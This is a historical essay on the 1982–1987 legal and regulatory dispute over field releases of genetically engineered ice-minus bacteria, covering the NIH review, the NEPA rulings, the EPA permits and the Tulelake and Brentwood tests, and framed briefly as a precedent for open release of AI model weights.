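# The ice-minus bacteria dispute of 1982 to 1987 as a precedent for releasing AI systems

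## What were ice-minus bacteria, and why was their release disputed?

Ice-minus bacteria are strains of *Pseudomonas*, a common group of plant-dwelling bacteria, that lack the gene for a protein that starts ice formation on leaves. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, engineered them in the early 1980s to protect crops from frost. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded and oversaw genetic engineering research, approved an outdoor test in June 1983. No test took place until April 1987, when a company sprayed its own version on a strawberry plot in California. This was the first officially approved outdoor release of genetically engineered microbes. Lawsuits, disputes between agencies, local opposition and the consequences of a violation by the company had delayed testing for nearly four years.

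The case is relevant to AI because developers face a similar step when they move a system from restricted use to open release. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, and critics of the ice-minus release had a similar worry about an organism that could multiply. How well the comparison holds depends on the biology and on the NIH rules in place when the application arrived.

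### How a bacterium starts a frost

Pure water can cool to about −38 °C before it freezes, according to *Toward Understanding Bacterial Ice Nucleation*, because ice can begin only when enough water molecules happen to fall into an ice-like arrangement. At milder temperatures, a particle has to act as a template for that arrangement. Purified mineral particles usually start ice only at −10 °C or lower, according to Vali and Schnell (2024) in *Looking Back*, but the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* can start it at −2 °C. On a −4 °C night, a plant with few of these bacteria may therefore escape injury while a heavily colonized neighbour freezes.

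The protein responsible sits in the bacterium's outer membrane. Its middle section repeats a sequence of 16 amino acids, and the repeats hold water molecules in an arrangement that ice can bind to, which lowers the energy barrier to forming the first crystal. One copy of the protein is too narrow to do this well. Renzer, de Almeida Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical assembly and environmental enhancement of bacterial ice nucleators*, combined freezing experiments with structural modelling and concluded that the copies line up side by side. Pairs start ice at around −8.6 °C, groups of six at around −4.3 °C, and groups of twelve or more at around −3.1 °C. The most active clusters are rare, occurring in about one cell in 10,000 according to Vali and Schnell. But a single crystal can freeze the water around it, and the ice then injures the plant and gives the bacteria access to its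 nutrients.

Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist, began this work at the University of Wisconsin, where his job was to find out why powder from dried, damaged leaves made corn plants more prone to frost. One sample turned cloudy over a weekend. The laboratory tested it anyway, found that it froze early, and isolated *P. syringae* from it.

Later, at Berkeley, Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos set out to remove the ice gene. They cut the bacterium's DNA into fragments, put the fragments into the laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, and looked for colonies that could now freeze water, since those must hold the gene. They then cut a piece out of the gene and returned the defective copy to *Pseudomonas*, where recombination, the natural exchange of matching stretches of DNA, swapped it for the working one. Their proposal covered *P. syringae* and a second plant bacterium, *Erwinia herbicola*, according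 to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, and the change in both was a deletion.

The laboratory strain with the deletion, ice-minus, was meant to protect crops by competing with the natural form, ice-plus, which already lives on them. A leaf has limited room and food for bacteria, so a grower would spray ice-minus early, before ice-plus had built up, to keep ice-plus out. By 1982 Lindow had shown in the laboratory that treated plants suffered less frost damage, according to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*. Only a field test could show whether the sprayed bacteria would persist in competition with wild ones. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a company in Oakland, California, pursued the same idea commercially under the trade name Frostban. Webster reported in *Release Also Frees Scientist* in 1987 that the company's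 material came from Lindow's laboratory.

### Spread and rainfall

Critics feared that the bacteria would spread beyond the plot, establish themselves elsewhere and disrupt the ecosystem. NIH had described the general problem in a 1976 environmental impact statement on laboratory work. It wrote that an escaped organism might multiply if it found a suitable niche, and that "cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent." NIH was describing accidental escapes, whereas the ice-minus scientists intended their bacteria to live outdoors and displace related bacteria. In 1984, a House of Representatives subcommittee called deliberate release, the intentional placing of an engineered organism in the open environment, a "low probability, high consequence risk."

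The subcommittee described the possible damage only in general terms. One possibility is that a large decline in ice-plus bacteria could change which pests survive the winter, since Vali and Schnell note that ice-nucleating bacteria also freeze insects and other small creatures. Several steps in this scenario are uncertain, and all of it depends on ice-minus spreading widely.

The other fear was that replacing ice-plus bacteria on the ground might reduce rainfall, if those bacteria help clouds to freeze. Members of the NIH committee that reviewed the Berkeley proposal raised this possibility in 1982, when there was very little evidence about it. Most rain over the continents begins as ice inside clouds, according to the 2022 review *Microbial ecology of the atmosphere*, and wind carries leaf bacteria upward. The plant pathologist David Sands had an early version of the idea that bacteria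 and rain form a cycle, but it drew little attention until more than 20 years later, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Snow Is Coming*.

Later research supports the mechanism but has not settled the size of the effect. Scientists have found ice-nucleating bacteria in rain, hail and snow. Chatziparaschos, Myriokefalitakis and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the global contribution of marine aerosols, terrestrial bioaerosols, and desert dust*, ran a global atmospheric model in which bacteria and fungal spores together were the main source of ice-starting particles at low altitudes between −10 and −20 °C. These biological particles supplied over 40 percent of the modelled total at midlatitudes, while desert dust dominated in colder air. But adding them did not improve the model's match with observations. The same paper cites a 2010 estimate that biological particles account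 for at most 0.6 percent of ice nucleation worldwide. The two percentages can both be right because the first counts particles able to start ice and the second counts freezing events, but neither isolates *P. syringae*. The 2023 review *The aeromicrobiome* found the evidence on these bacteria's role in rain still unclear.

So the fear about rainfall rested on a real process, but it was a poor objection to one small test, because a potato plot cannot change the weather. Ice-minus could affect rainfall only if it replaced ice-plus across whole regions, either by spreading unaided or through commercial spraying on a very large scale. The concern about rain was therefore a concern about spread, or about what would follow if the test succeeded.

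### The "already in nature" argument

The university answered both fears by pointing out that bacteria of this kind already existed. Natural mutation produces *Pseudomonas* that do not trigger frost, and *Diversity and Abundance of Ice Nucleating Strains of Pseudomonas syringae* notes that some wild strains lack the ice gene. Researchers had also used mutants made with chemicals, and the university told the courts that no "untoward environmental consequences" had followed. Judge George MacKinnon found this persuasive. In a concurring opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling on the Berkeley test, MacKinnon wrote that organisms much like those already living at the site, and subject to the same natural controls, would seem to present no risk.

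The majority answered the university persuasively in a footnote. Lindow and Panopoulos had stressed in their proposal that the engineered bacteria would have greater "genetic stability" and "competitive fitness" than the chemical mutants. At oral argument, the university conceded that the natural mutants, too, were probably less stable and less competitive than the engineered strain. The mutants' harmless record is therefore little evidence of what would happen if ice-minus bacteria outcompeted other bacteria on the leaf, as the product was meant to do.

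This reply defeats the claim that experience with natural mutants had settled the matter, but it does not show that the engineered strain was dangerous, or even that it would spread. Chemical treatment tends to damage other genes along with the intended one, so outcompeting a chemical mutant is weak evidence that a strain would spread. Predicting spread requires a comparison with ice-plus bacteria, which neither the proposal's remark nor the university's concession makes. The deletion may well be a handicap against ice-plus bacteria, since they use frost to get at a plant's nutrients. A careful reviewer in 1983 could reasonably have guessed that ice-minus would do well where people sprayed it in quantity and decline elsewhere, but deciding the case required measurements of survival and movement.

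Scientific opinion later settled near this position. A white paper from the National Academy of Sciences in September 1987 found no evidence that engineered organisms pose unique hazards, and recommended that regulators judge an organism by its relevant properties rather than by how it was made. This supports MacKinnon's view that genetic engineering was not in itself a cause for alarm. It also supports the footnote, because competitiveness is one of the properties that affect risk. According to the National Academies, by 1989 federal agencies usually asked applicants for data on how well an organism was likely to compete in the environment.

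### From containment to release

NIH had no such list of questions in 1982. Its rules arose from concern about laboratory accidents and relied mainly on containment, the physical or biological barriers that keep an organism inside the laboratory.

Those worries came from scientists. A 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, and the academy appointed a panel. The panel recommended a temporary halt to certain experiments, an NIH committee to write guidelines, and an international conference (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. At the international conference, held in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists agreed on terms for resuming the work they had voluntarily stopped (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and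 Recombinant DNA*).

The NIH guidelines of 1976 turned that agreement into rules. According to Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, they assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and biological containment. They also banned five categories of experiment outright, including deliberate release. The ban on release had little effect on researchers, since the NIH director at the time, Donald Fredrickson, considered such releases not yet feasible. He added that NIH could reconsider the ban if this changed, and that the potential environmental impact would then be the most important consideration.

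After two years of laboratory experience, NIH concluded that it had overestimated many of the risks, and in 1978 it relaxed the containment standards. The same revision let the director waive the five prohibitions case by case, on the advice of the RAC and after public notice. To qualify, an experiment had to present "no significant risk to health or the environment." But the safety record behind the revision came from organisms kept indoors, so it gave the director little evidence about an organism meant to thrive outside. Commentators asked for more definite standards on when a release should qualify for a waiver. Fredrickson acknowledged the need and said he would refer the matter to the RAC. At the time of the 1985 ruling there were still no such standards, and the parties could report only that the RAC was taking steps to develop some.

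The gap did no harm for several years. The director approved a field test of engineered corn from Stanford in 1981 and one of tomato and tobacco plants from Cornell in April 1983, but technical problems stopped both. The Berkeley bacteria would be the first approved release to go ahead, and bacteria are much harder than corn plants to count or remove from a field.

Lindow and Panopoulos applied for permission on September 17, 1982, because the guidelines bound every institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research. They proposed to treat potatoes, tomatoes, beans and other crops at six sites, with respirators for the workers who applied the bacteria. NIH published a notice inviting comment, and nobody responded. When the RAC met on October 25, members raised concerns about the number of sites, the lack of adequate information and the possible effect on rainfall. The committee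 voted seven to five, with two abstentions, to recommend approval, but the NIH director postponed the decision and suggested further consideration.

The scientists modified their proposal, cutting the six sites to one, and the RAC endorsed it by 19 votes to 0 on April 11, 1983. MacKinnon saw this as evidence of care, because a close vote had led to a second look and then to a smaller experiment that every member could support. That view has some merit, since a single site means fewer bacteria and makes them easier to monitor. But cutting the number of sites did not show what the bacteria would do if they escaped, and the rainfall question was no closer to an answer in April than it had been in October. The committee had no standards for what evidence a release required, so a smaller test was enough to win unanimous approval.

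The NIH director gave final approval on June 1, 1983, and the scientists planned to treat their potatoes that October. On September 14, Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who headed the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued to stop them. He had raised no objection during the NIH review.

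## What did the courts stop, and on what grounds?

Rifkin's suit was brought under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the US law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. To win, the plaintiffs had to show that NIH had skipped that study or done it inadequately, but not that ice-minus bacteria would do any harm. No court in the dispute found that the bacteria would.

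### How NEPA reached a potato field

NEPA, which took effect on January 1, 1970, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement is a detailed study of the likely effects, the unavoidable damage and the alternatives. An agency could otherwise avoid this work by announcing that an action would have no significant effect, so federal regulations require it to support that claim by publishing an environmental assessment, a short document with enough analysis to show whether a full statement is necessary. The agency still makes the final decision and may go ahead even after describing a serious risk.

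The University of California argued that a court had no power under NEPA to stop its experiment because the university is not a federal agency. But Berkeley took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so it could not lawfully spray without NIH's approval, whether or not NIH was paying for the test itself. That approval was a federal action, and the government conceded that it was a major one. The D.C. Circuit rejected as "completely meritless" the university's fallback argument that it could rely on the approval even if NIH had violated NEPA in granting it.

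The Foundation on Economic Trends sued, joined by two other environmental groups and two individuals, Rifkin and Michael W. Fox. They complained that NIH had approved the Berkeley test without an environmental assessment or an impact statement. They also made a much broader complaint, that NIH had opened the way to deliberate release in 1978 without studying the consequences, and that it should have written a programmatic impact statement, a full environmental study of a whole class of actions, once applications began to arrive. Peter Raven, director of the Missouri Botanical Garden, filed an affidavit in support. According to EBSCO, he objected that the scientists had done too little testing, that the RAC had no ecologist to comment on a release, and that nobody knew what effect displacing the native bacteria would have.

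### The injunction of May 1984

The university postponed the test while its legality was in doubt, then rescheduled it for about May 25, 1984. On May 16, Judge John Sirica of the federal district court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge considers whether the plaintiffs are likely to win and whether the possible harms and the public interest favor waiting.

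Sirica began by saying that the court had "no desire, authority, or competence" to speculate about the benefits and hazards of genetic engineering. Even the plaintiffs' lawyer had said that nobody was questioning the scientists' wisdom or qualifications. Sirica asked whether NIH had taken what earlier rulings called a "hard look." To meet that standard, NIH had to identify the relevant environmental concerns and then make a convincing case that the effects would be insignificant, or that changes to the project had made them so.

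Sirica found very little to examine. NIH had written two short assessments for the 1978 revision of its guidelines. In the first, it promised to consider the environment carefully in future decisions to waive the ban on release. The second did not discuss release. As Sirica read the documents, the only stated reason for allowing waivers was to permit research into the risks, yet the director had refused to limit waivers to such research. Sirica concluded that without written criteria, the standard for a release was in practice "whatever it takes to win the confidence of" a majority of the RAC, and then of the director.

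NIH had produced no environmental document for the Berkeley test. The university called the demand for one a "fit of formalism," because the RAC had discussed the proposal and the scientists had revised it. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied with questions that nobody seemed to have asked, such as whether it was prudent to use potatoes as the test crop in an area where farmers grew potatoes. A non-specialist could have raised that question, and a written assessment might have prompted somebody at NIH to answer it.

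The government also argued that NIH's review was the "functional equivalent" of a NEPA study. Courts had accepted this defense from agencies whose main work is protecting the environment. Sirica doubted that NIH, a medical research agency, was one of them, and he found that in any case it had no standards of its own to replace NEPA's.

Sirica's order stopped the Berkeley test and barred NIH from approving any other deliberate release at the institutions it funded. NIH had denied that it was running a "program" of releases that required a programmatic statement. Sirica pointed out that NIH had already approved three experiments and would certainly receive more requests. If the three had met a common safety threshold, a programmatic statement could specify it.

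### One sentence on dispersal

On February 27, 1985, the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the Berkeley test and lifted the general halt. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the court, found that NIH's worst failure was its treatment of dispersal. NIH had named this hazard in its own impact statement, yet the record of the Berkeley review mentioned it in only one sentence, in the RAC's minutes for April 1983. In it, a committee evaluator noted that air or insects might carry some bacteria off the plot, but that very few living cells would be involved and natural processes would limit their survival. The evaluator had taken the sentence almost verbatim from Lindow and Panopoulos's proposal.

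The sentence may well have been true, but a small number is not very reassuring when bacteria can multiply, and nobody at NIH had asked what would happen if a few cells did establish themselves elsewhere. A reviewer who repeats the applicants' own answer also gives little reason to think that anyone has checked it.

The government still insisted that NIH's only mistake was failing to publish its review under the title "Environmental Assessment." Wright, plainly exasperated, wrote that NIH had to "attempt to evaluate seriously the risk" that bacteria leaving the site would cause ecological disruption, whatever it called the document. Stating that the effects were unknown was not enough, because under the regulations high uncertainty counts in favor of a full impact statement. The court did not order a full statement, however. NIH could avoid one by showing that the test did not pose the danger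 it had earlier identified, or by explaining why it now saw that danger differently.

This was a fairly modest demand, and the university's lawyer, David Dorinson, seems to have thought so too. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, quotes him just after the ruling as hoping the experiment could still take place that spring.

The plaintiffs had to prove little about the bacteria, as Wright's discussion of injury shows most clearly. A court weighing an injunction considers whether the plaintiffs face irreparable harm without one, and the university played down any harm its test could do. Wright answered that going ahead without adequate study would itself be the irreparable injury. By that reasoning, the plaintiffs could win without evidence that ice-minus would damage any plants. The court enforced a duty to examine the risk and left NIH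 to determine how large the risk was.

The court lifted the general halt for two reasons. First, the 1978 revision had not committed NIH to anything, since the director could still refuse each application. Second, if NIH examined every release properly, the lack of a programmatic statement would not necessarily obstruct environmental review. Wright told NIH to consider writing one and warned that, without that consideration, individual approvals would probably be unlawful. NIH had already declined to write one in January 1984, but the court found that refusal "completely conclusory."

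Kimball thought requiring a specific assessment was "a good compromise." Scientists should know a good deal about an organism they are about to spray, even though they can say little about those nobody has yet proposed to release. This argument is persuasive for hazards that a single test could create. It is less persuasive for effects that would appear only after many releases, such as the feared loss of rainfall, because scientists could truthfully report in each assessment that the small plot was harmless.

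### Should the Foundation have objected earlier?

The university's best procedural argument was that the Foundation had stayed silent when NIH invited comments. Courts normally refuse to hear a claim that nobody first raised with the agency. The majority made an exception because the issue was of great public importance and because NIH could hardly claim surprise about a hazard it had identified itself. In a footnote, the majority added that the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, was never meant to limit access to the courts to people who read it closely.

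Judge MacKinnon disagreed on this point in his concurrence. He thought the usual exceptions covered parties who had appeared before the agency, and the Foundation never had. Had it objected in time, NIH and the university would probably have responded, and the courts would have had a better record or perhaps no case to decide. He could understand why knowledgeable scientists had approved the test unanimously. He thought an assessment would mainly reassure a public "easily frightened by new scientific experiments" and gather evidence scattered through a long record. But he conceded that the record showed attention to "many, but not all" of the environmental issues.

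MacKinnon was more worried about delay. He cited the long litigation over the Alaska pipeline and nuclear power plants, and wrote that it would be "a national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled genetic engineering in the same way. He opposed a programmatic statement partly because opponents could use it to cause more delay. He did not dissent, though, because the issues were new and important and the case was going back to NIH, where everyone could now do what they should have done at the start.

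MacKinnon was right that the Foundation objected at a bad time for the scientists. A letter in the autumn of 1982 would have disrupted their work much less than a lawsuit a few weeks before planting. But a letter might not have produced the missing analysis. Sirica noted that members of the public had already told NIH that any deliberate release would need a NEPA document, and that NIH had rejected the demand. The RAC's own members had also raised doubts, which led to only the one sentence on dispersal.

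### Companies and the EPA

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. Firms such as AGS submitted their proposals voluntarily, and Sirica had exempted these submissions from his injunction because NIH neither funded nor controlled the work. Rifkin did, however, obtain a court order that kept the RAC from discussing AGS's proposed release in a closed session, according to the press report *NIH Settlement February 16 1984* (1984).

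In the fall of 1984 the Foundation asked the court to block NIH approval of private companies' releases as well. Chief Judge Aubrey Robinson refused on June 25, 1985. The appeals court had just lifted the general halt, and Robinson saw the new request as an attempt to expand that part of the injunction. Because companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, he found "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms," as the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported. This had the odd result that a university needed a NEPA review to spray one plot, while a company that hoped to sell much the same bacteria to farmers did not.

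By then the company faced a different regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 1984 the EPA had announced that anyone planning to test a genetically engineered microbe as a pesticide must notify it first, so that it could decide whether the test needed a permit. Its staff thought the AGS test unlikely to pose significant risks, but they wanted more information before allowing it. They asked whether the bacteria might survive, spread from the site or affect rainfall, and later requested data on how well the bacteria competed and whether they could cause disease. Five university scientists reviewed the staff's conclusions.

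This time the Foundation did comment. It questioned EPA's conclusions about competitiveness, disease and the atmosphere, and urged more laboratory work. EPA staff contacted the scientists the Foundation had cited on rainfall, consulted other meteorologists, and replied to the comments in writing. The agency issued the permits on November 14, 1985. The Foundation sued the same day.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), Judge Hogan of the federal district court in Washington refused on March 6 to block the permits. The "functional equivalent" defense, which had failed for NIH, succeeded for EPA because pesticide law already required it to consider environmental harm. EPA appeared to have considered each of the Foundation's objections, and Hogan said that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. He called the record "at worst,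 equivocal" on the plaintiffs' claims. MacKinnon's prediction was half right, since objecting early produced a fuller record, which helped EPA win, but did not prevent the lawsuit.

Hogan let the permits stand but postponed a final decision because EPA might still revoke them. The agency was investigating media reports that AGS had already tested the bacteria outdoors without permission. There was no immediate danger of a release, since a temporary county ban and an agreement between the parties ruled out spraying until late March.

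Two wider challenges failed on December 22, 1986. In a second case named *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the plaintiffs tried to make EPA set standards of financial responsibility for anyone releasing engineered pesticides. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Johnson* (1986), they challenged the definitions in the government's new framework for regulating biotechnology. The court held in both cases that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue.

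### The Sacramento rulings

Opponents had more success, for a while, under state law. In early August 1986, two days before the planned Berkeley test, Judge A. Richard Backus of the Sacramento County Superior Court issued a temporary restraining order. The plaintiffs included the Foundation, four residents of Tulelake, where the plot was, and a Sacramento group called Californians for Responsible Toxics Management. They argued that the state agriculture department had not followed California's environmental review law. Backus, like the federal judges, did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. *Court Delays Test of Altered Bacteria by UC*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that when he set a date for a full hearing, he observed that neither the university nor the state could name any adverse effect of waiting. The university then settled, agreeing to delay the test until the spring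 of 1987 while further environmental studies went ahead.

The Sacramento group returned to the same court in April 1987 to stop the AGS test until there was a formal environmental impact report, which might have taken another year (Marina, 1987, *Judge delays Brentwood test of gene-altered frost inhibitor*). Judge Darrel Lewis postponed his decision for a week. John Bedbrook of AGS said the company was happy to see him take the time to decide on the merits.

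On April 23 Lewis refused to halt the test, ruling that there was "no credible evidence" it could cause any harm (Baskin, 1987, *Testing The Future*). This was the closest any court order in the dispute came to judging the danger itself. Lewis was ruling on the plaintiffs' evidence, and his decision did not prove that the bacteria would stay where AGS put them. When the company sprayed its strawberries the next morning, EPA and state technicians began collecting samples to check whether the bacteria spread.

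## Why did release take until 1987, and what followed?

AGS sprayed its strawberries on April 24, 1987, nearly 47 months after NIH approved the Berkeley test on June 1, 1983. Judge Sirica's general halt on releases lasted a little over nine of those months, from May 16, 1984, to February 27, 1985, and did not apply to companies such as AGS. Most of the delay therefore had other causes.

The university postponed the Berkeley test for almost a year before Sirica ruled, because the Foundation's suit was pending. Another two years passed between Sirica's order and May 13, 1986, when the EPA granted Lindow a permit. The appeals court had ended the general halt but left the order against this test in place, and Lindow spent the time on environmental studies and outside reviews. When the permit was imminent, a university spokesman said the test could begin within a week. The university later chose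 August 6, but the Sacramento lawsuit and settlement delayed the test until the following spring.

AGS faced different obstacles. It notified the EPA of its plans in November 1984 and received its permits a year later. It intended to spray that winter but waited another 17 months, although no court order delayed the test for more than about a week.

### Agencies without a settled procedure

In early 1984 nobody had clear authority over the release of engineered microbes. *Watch on human experiments* (Budiansky, 1984) reported that the EPA planned to regulate releases eventually under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but was content to leave companies' proposals to the RAC until it had its own rules. Congressional staff questioned whether the committee had enough knowledge or administrative support to cope if many companies began applying.

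That October the EPA turned to pesticide law instead. In February 1985 it replied to AGS's notice, telling the company that it would need a permit and would have to supply more data (EPA 1985). AGS applied in July, and the EPA issued the permits in November. The EPA took about seven months of the year between notice and permits, which seems reasonable for the first case of its kind. But Baskin notes that AGS had first sought permission in 1983, when the EPA had no procedure for such a test.

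Other agencies were slower. In March 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Agriculture still had no well-defined structure for approving releases (GAO's *Biotechnology*, 1986). The White House proposed a Coordinated Framework for biotechnology in 1984 and issued the final version on June 26, 1986, dividing regulation among existing agencies under existing laws. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, objected that Congress had written those laws for finished products, not for research such as field tests. She also pointed out that regulators, however they are organized, must judge the risk of a release in advance, though nobody can assess it completely until the experiment is over.

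The EPA had granted permits to both AGS and Lindow before the framework was final, so the framework did not make the ice-minus tests possible. By the summer of 1986 the remaining obstacles were mostly in California.

### The trees on the roof

In February 1985, while the EPA was still deciding what to ask of AGS, the company injected Frostban into trees in planters on the roof of its Oakland building. EPA rules required AGS to give notice before testing an engineered microbe outdoors, but it had given none. Company officials argued that the bark kept the bacteria contained. The EPA disagreed, because bacteria could leak out with the sap and insects feeding on the sap could carry them away, according to Synapse's *Genetic Releases Fuel Controversy* (1986).

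One tree developed a canker, a patch of diseased bark, and AGS left this out of its permit application. The omission was arguably worse than the injections, because the EPA had granted the permits partly because the company's data indicated that neither strain caused disease in plants. The canker did not prove that Frostban was harmful, but the EPA needed to know about it to decide whether to trust the company's data.

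In late March 1986 the EPA proposed a $20,000 fine and suspended the permit until AGS repeated the tree tests indoors. The agency said the company had "knowingly falsified" its application, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*. It later cut the fine to $13,000. The EPA restored the permit in September, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *For AGS, the Chill Is Gone*, and in February 1987 it was about to approve the test again, this time at a new site.

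### Monterey and Tulelake

AGS had already lost access to its field before the suspension. In February 1986 the supervisors of Monterey County, where the company planned to spray, voted unanimously to ban the test for 45 days. AGS had not consulted local officials before choosing the site. Residents complained that the EPA had called the area remote without visiting it, when there were homes within half a mile of the plot.

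State officials threatened to sue over the ban because California generally forbade counties to regulate pesticides, and state and federal law counted a living organism as a pesticide if people used it to inhibit other organisms. The county's lawyer replied that a duck that eats snails is still a duck, and that a county may decide where people keep animals, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium*. The supervisors extended the ban to May 12 and later adopted a zoning ordinance with strict conditions for such tests. AGS gave up on testing in the county in August.

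AGS's research director, John Bedbrook, later said, "We focused on the regulatory process; in hindsight, we made an error." For its next attempt, at Brentwood in Contra Costa County, the company hired three public relations agencies and spent nearly 10 percent of its budget and staff time getting the project approved.

At Tulelake the university did not need the county's consent, because local land-use law does not bind a state agency. The supervisors of both neighbouring counties passed resolutions against the test anyway. Some residents worried about health and thought the monitoring plan inadequate. Potato growers objected for more commercial reasons, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *The Worries Build Over the Release of Bacteria Altered in the Laboratory* (1986). Potatoes were selling for as little as $2 per hundred pounds and cost about $4.50 to grow, so farmers did not want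 to frighten consumers for a product that promised even larger harvests. This worry did not depend on whether the bacteria were dangerous, so more safety data would not have removed it.

### Was this a moratorium imposed by activists?

One could say that activists imposed a moratorium in practice during these years, though no law had declared one. Without the Foundation's first suit, Lindow would probably have treated his potatoes in October 1983. The Foundation also joined the Sacramento case that made him miss the 1986 season. Vandals uprooted most of the Brentwood strawberries hours before the spraying, and about half of the 4,000 potato plants at Tulelake a month later. The radical environmental group Earth First! claimed responsibility for the damage at Tulelake. Researchers replanted at both sites and continued the tests.

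Some companies also left the field. Winston Brill of the biotechnology company Agracetus telephoned research directors and concluded that "more than a handful" of firms had stopped working on engineered microbes. But his own company had stayed away from microbes, and he also thought that firms simply needed products they could sell sooner. The industry's trade association ran a quick survey to check, but received too few replies to draw a conclusion. Baskin suggests that companies may have wanted to keep their plans secret and their investors optimistic.

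Several of the people who wanted a halt, or caused one, were not activists. In February 1984, the staff of the House Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight urged a moratorium in *The environmental implications of genetic engineering*. The Monterey supervisors were elected officials responding to their constituents. AGS lost its permit through its own conduct, and Roger Salquist, who ran the rival company Calgene, said AGS had "made virtually every mistake a company could make."

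"Moratorium" is also too broad, because other outdoor work continued, some of it with engineered organisms. While court cases delayed the engineered strains, Lindow and AGS both field-tested frost-retarding bacteria they had made with older methods, such as chemicals or radiation. Growers planted a few engineered crops with little publicity. In the autumn of 1985, researchers in Illinois inoculated 500 piglets with a live vaccine made from an engineered virus. Critics complained that some of this work lacked authorization or proper supervision.

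The delay affected the open-air release of live engineered bacteria. Activists started and prolonged it, but they could do so because NIH had not done its analysis, and later because AGS had broken the rules and local people had their own objections. Federal agencies also had to work out a procedure, which would have taken time even without a lawsuit.

### What the field tests found

Lindow used part of the delay to compare ice-minus with the natural strains it came from, a comparison that had been missing in 1983. His team grew both on about 65 plant species that the bacteria might encounter near the site. Lindow (1989) reported in *Release and Behavior of Recombinant Bacteria in Field Studies* that the two survived in similar numbers, competed equally well, and died off quickly in soil. The team also released the natural parent strains outdoors under similar conditions and measured how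 far they travelled. Their numbers were highest near the release point and fell with distance.

These results settled much of the old argument about "competitive fitness." The deletion did not make the bacteria more aggressive or noticeably weaken them on the leaf. Ice-minus could therefore be expected to remain dominant on a leaf if it arrived first in large numbers, but to displace few bacteria already living on one.

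The Tulelake test began on April 29, 1987, on a plot of about half an acre. Lindow coated pieces of seed potato with a litre of liquid containing about three trillion bacteria of each of two strains, planted them, and sprayed the young plants in late May. Bare soil surrounded the plot so that stray bacteria would have no leaves to live on. Over the summer the researchers took some 80,000 samples and tested them with DNA probes that detected only the engineered strains.

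Researchers found large numbers of the bacteria in the plot and within about 10 metres of it, but very few farther away. EBSCO's summary that they "did not spread outside the treated area" is slightly inaccurate, since some did travel. But Lindow never detected them on plants or objects outside the plot, which he said was because few cells got that far and the plants there already carried other bacteria. These measurements were close to the 1983 prediction in the disputed sentence of the RAC's minutes.

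The engineered bacteria remained numerous on the treated potatoes for several weeks. After two early-season frosts, treated plants had 80 percent less frost injury than untreated ones, according to EBSCO. At the end of the season, the team burned off the plant tops, dug up the tubers and sterilized them with steam. Afterward, it could find no engineered bacteria at the site. That result is encouraging, but removing bacteria from a small plot ringed with bare soil is much easier than removing them from a farming region.

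The results at Brentwood were less clear. AGS sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants while the EPA ran more than 60 air samplers around the plot. Scientists then collected leaves and other samples for six weeks and found no problems. Treated plants survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated ones, but AGS showed this by chilling plants from the plot in a laboratory. EBSCO describes the strawberry results as less significant than those for potatoes because the untreated plants already carried natural bacteria that did not form ice. Those bacteria were already keeping ice-plus bacteria off the leaves, so the spray could add little protection.

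AGS ran a larger test at Brentwood from December 1987 to April 1988, with four applications to 17,500 plants on nearly an acre. Its president, Joseph Bouckaert, said that Frostban had "effectively protected strawberry plants from the natural bacteria that cause frost to form," according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *The State* (1988). The company's account was preliminary and did not include a figure for crop damage prevented. Lindow was also preparing another test that spring. Neither project attracted much attention from reporters or from the groups that had sued over the earlier tests.

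Other releases soon followed, including Monsanto's test of an engineered marker bacterium in South Carolina in November 1987. By 1991 regulators had granted permits for field tests of more than 180 engineered plants and microorganisms, although researchers carried out far fewer releases than the permits allowed. The halt on live engineered bacteria ended soon after the first tests, but the ice-minus product still did not reach farmers.

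### Why nobody sold engineered ice-minus

AGS hoped to have Frostban on sale by 1990 and estimated its market at $300 million a year. It never sold an engineered version. In *Tales of Woe*, Henry Miller (2019) blames the EPA. Miller had written the Food and Drug Administration's analysis of the proposed test, which found the risk negligible. He considers it absurd that the EPA treated ice-minus as a pesticide, and writes that by the same logic it could regulate dustbin lids because they keep out raccoons. His more serious complaint is that the rules depended on how scientists had made a strain. A company could test bacteria with the same trait on up to 10 acres without federal review if it had made them with older methods. In Miller's account, the cost of testing and the expense and stigma of registering a pesticide discouraged further work.

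Lindow spent about $100,000 meeting the EPA's requirements, according to the Inside Climate News article *Ice-fighting Bacteria Could Help California Crops Survive Frost*. He told a reporter in 1988 that monitoring had taken time away from other research. The unequal treatment was also hard to defend once the National Academy of Sciences had advised regulators to look at an organism's properties.

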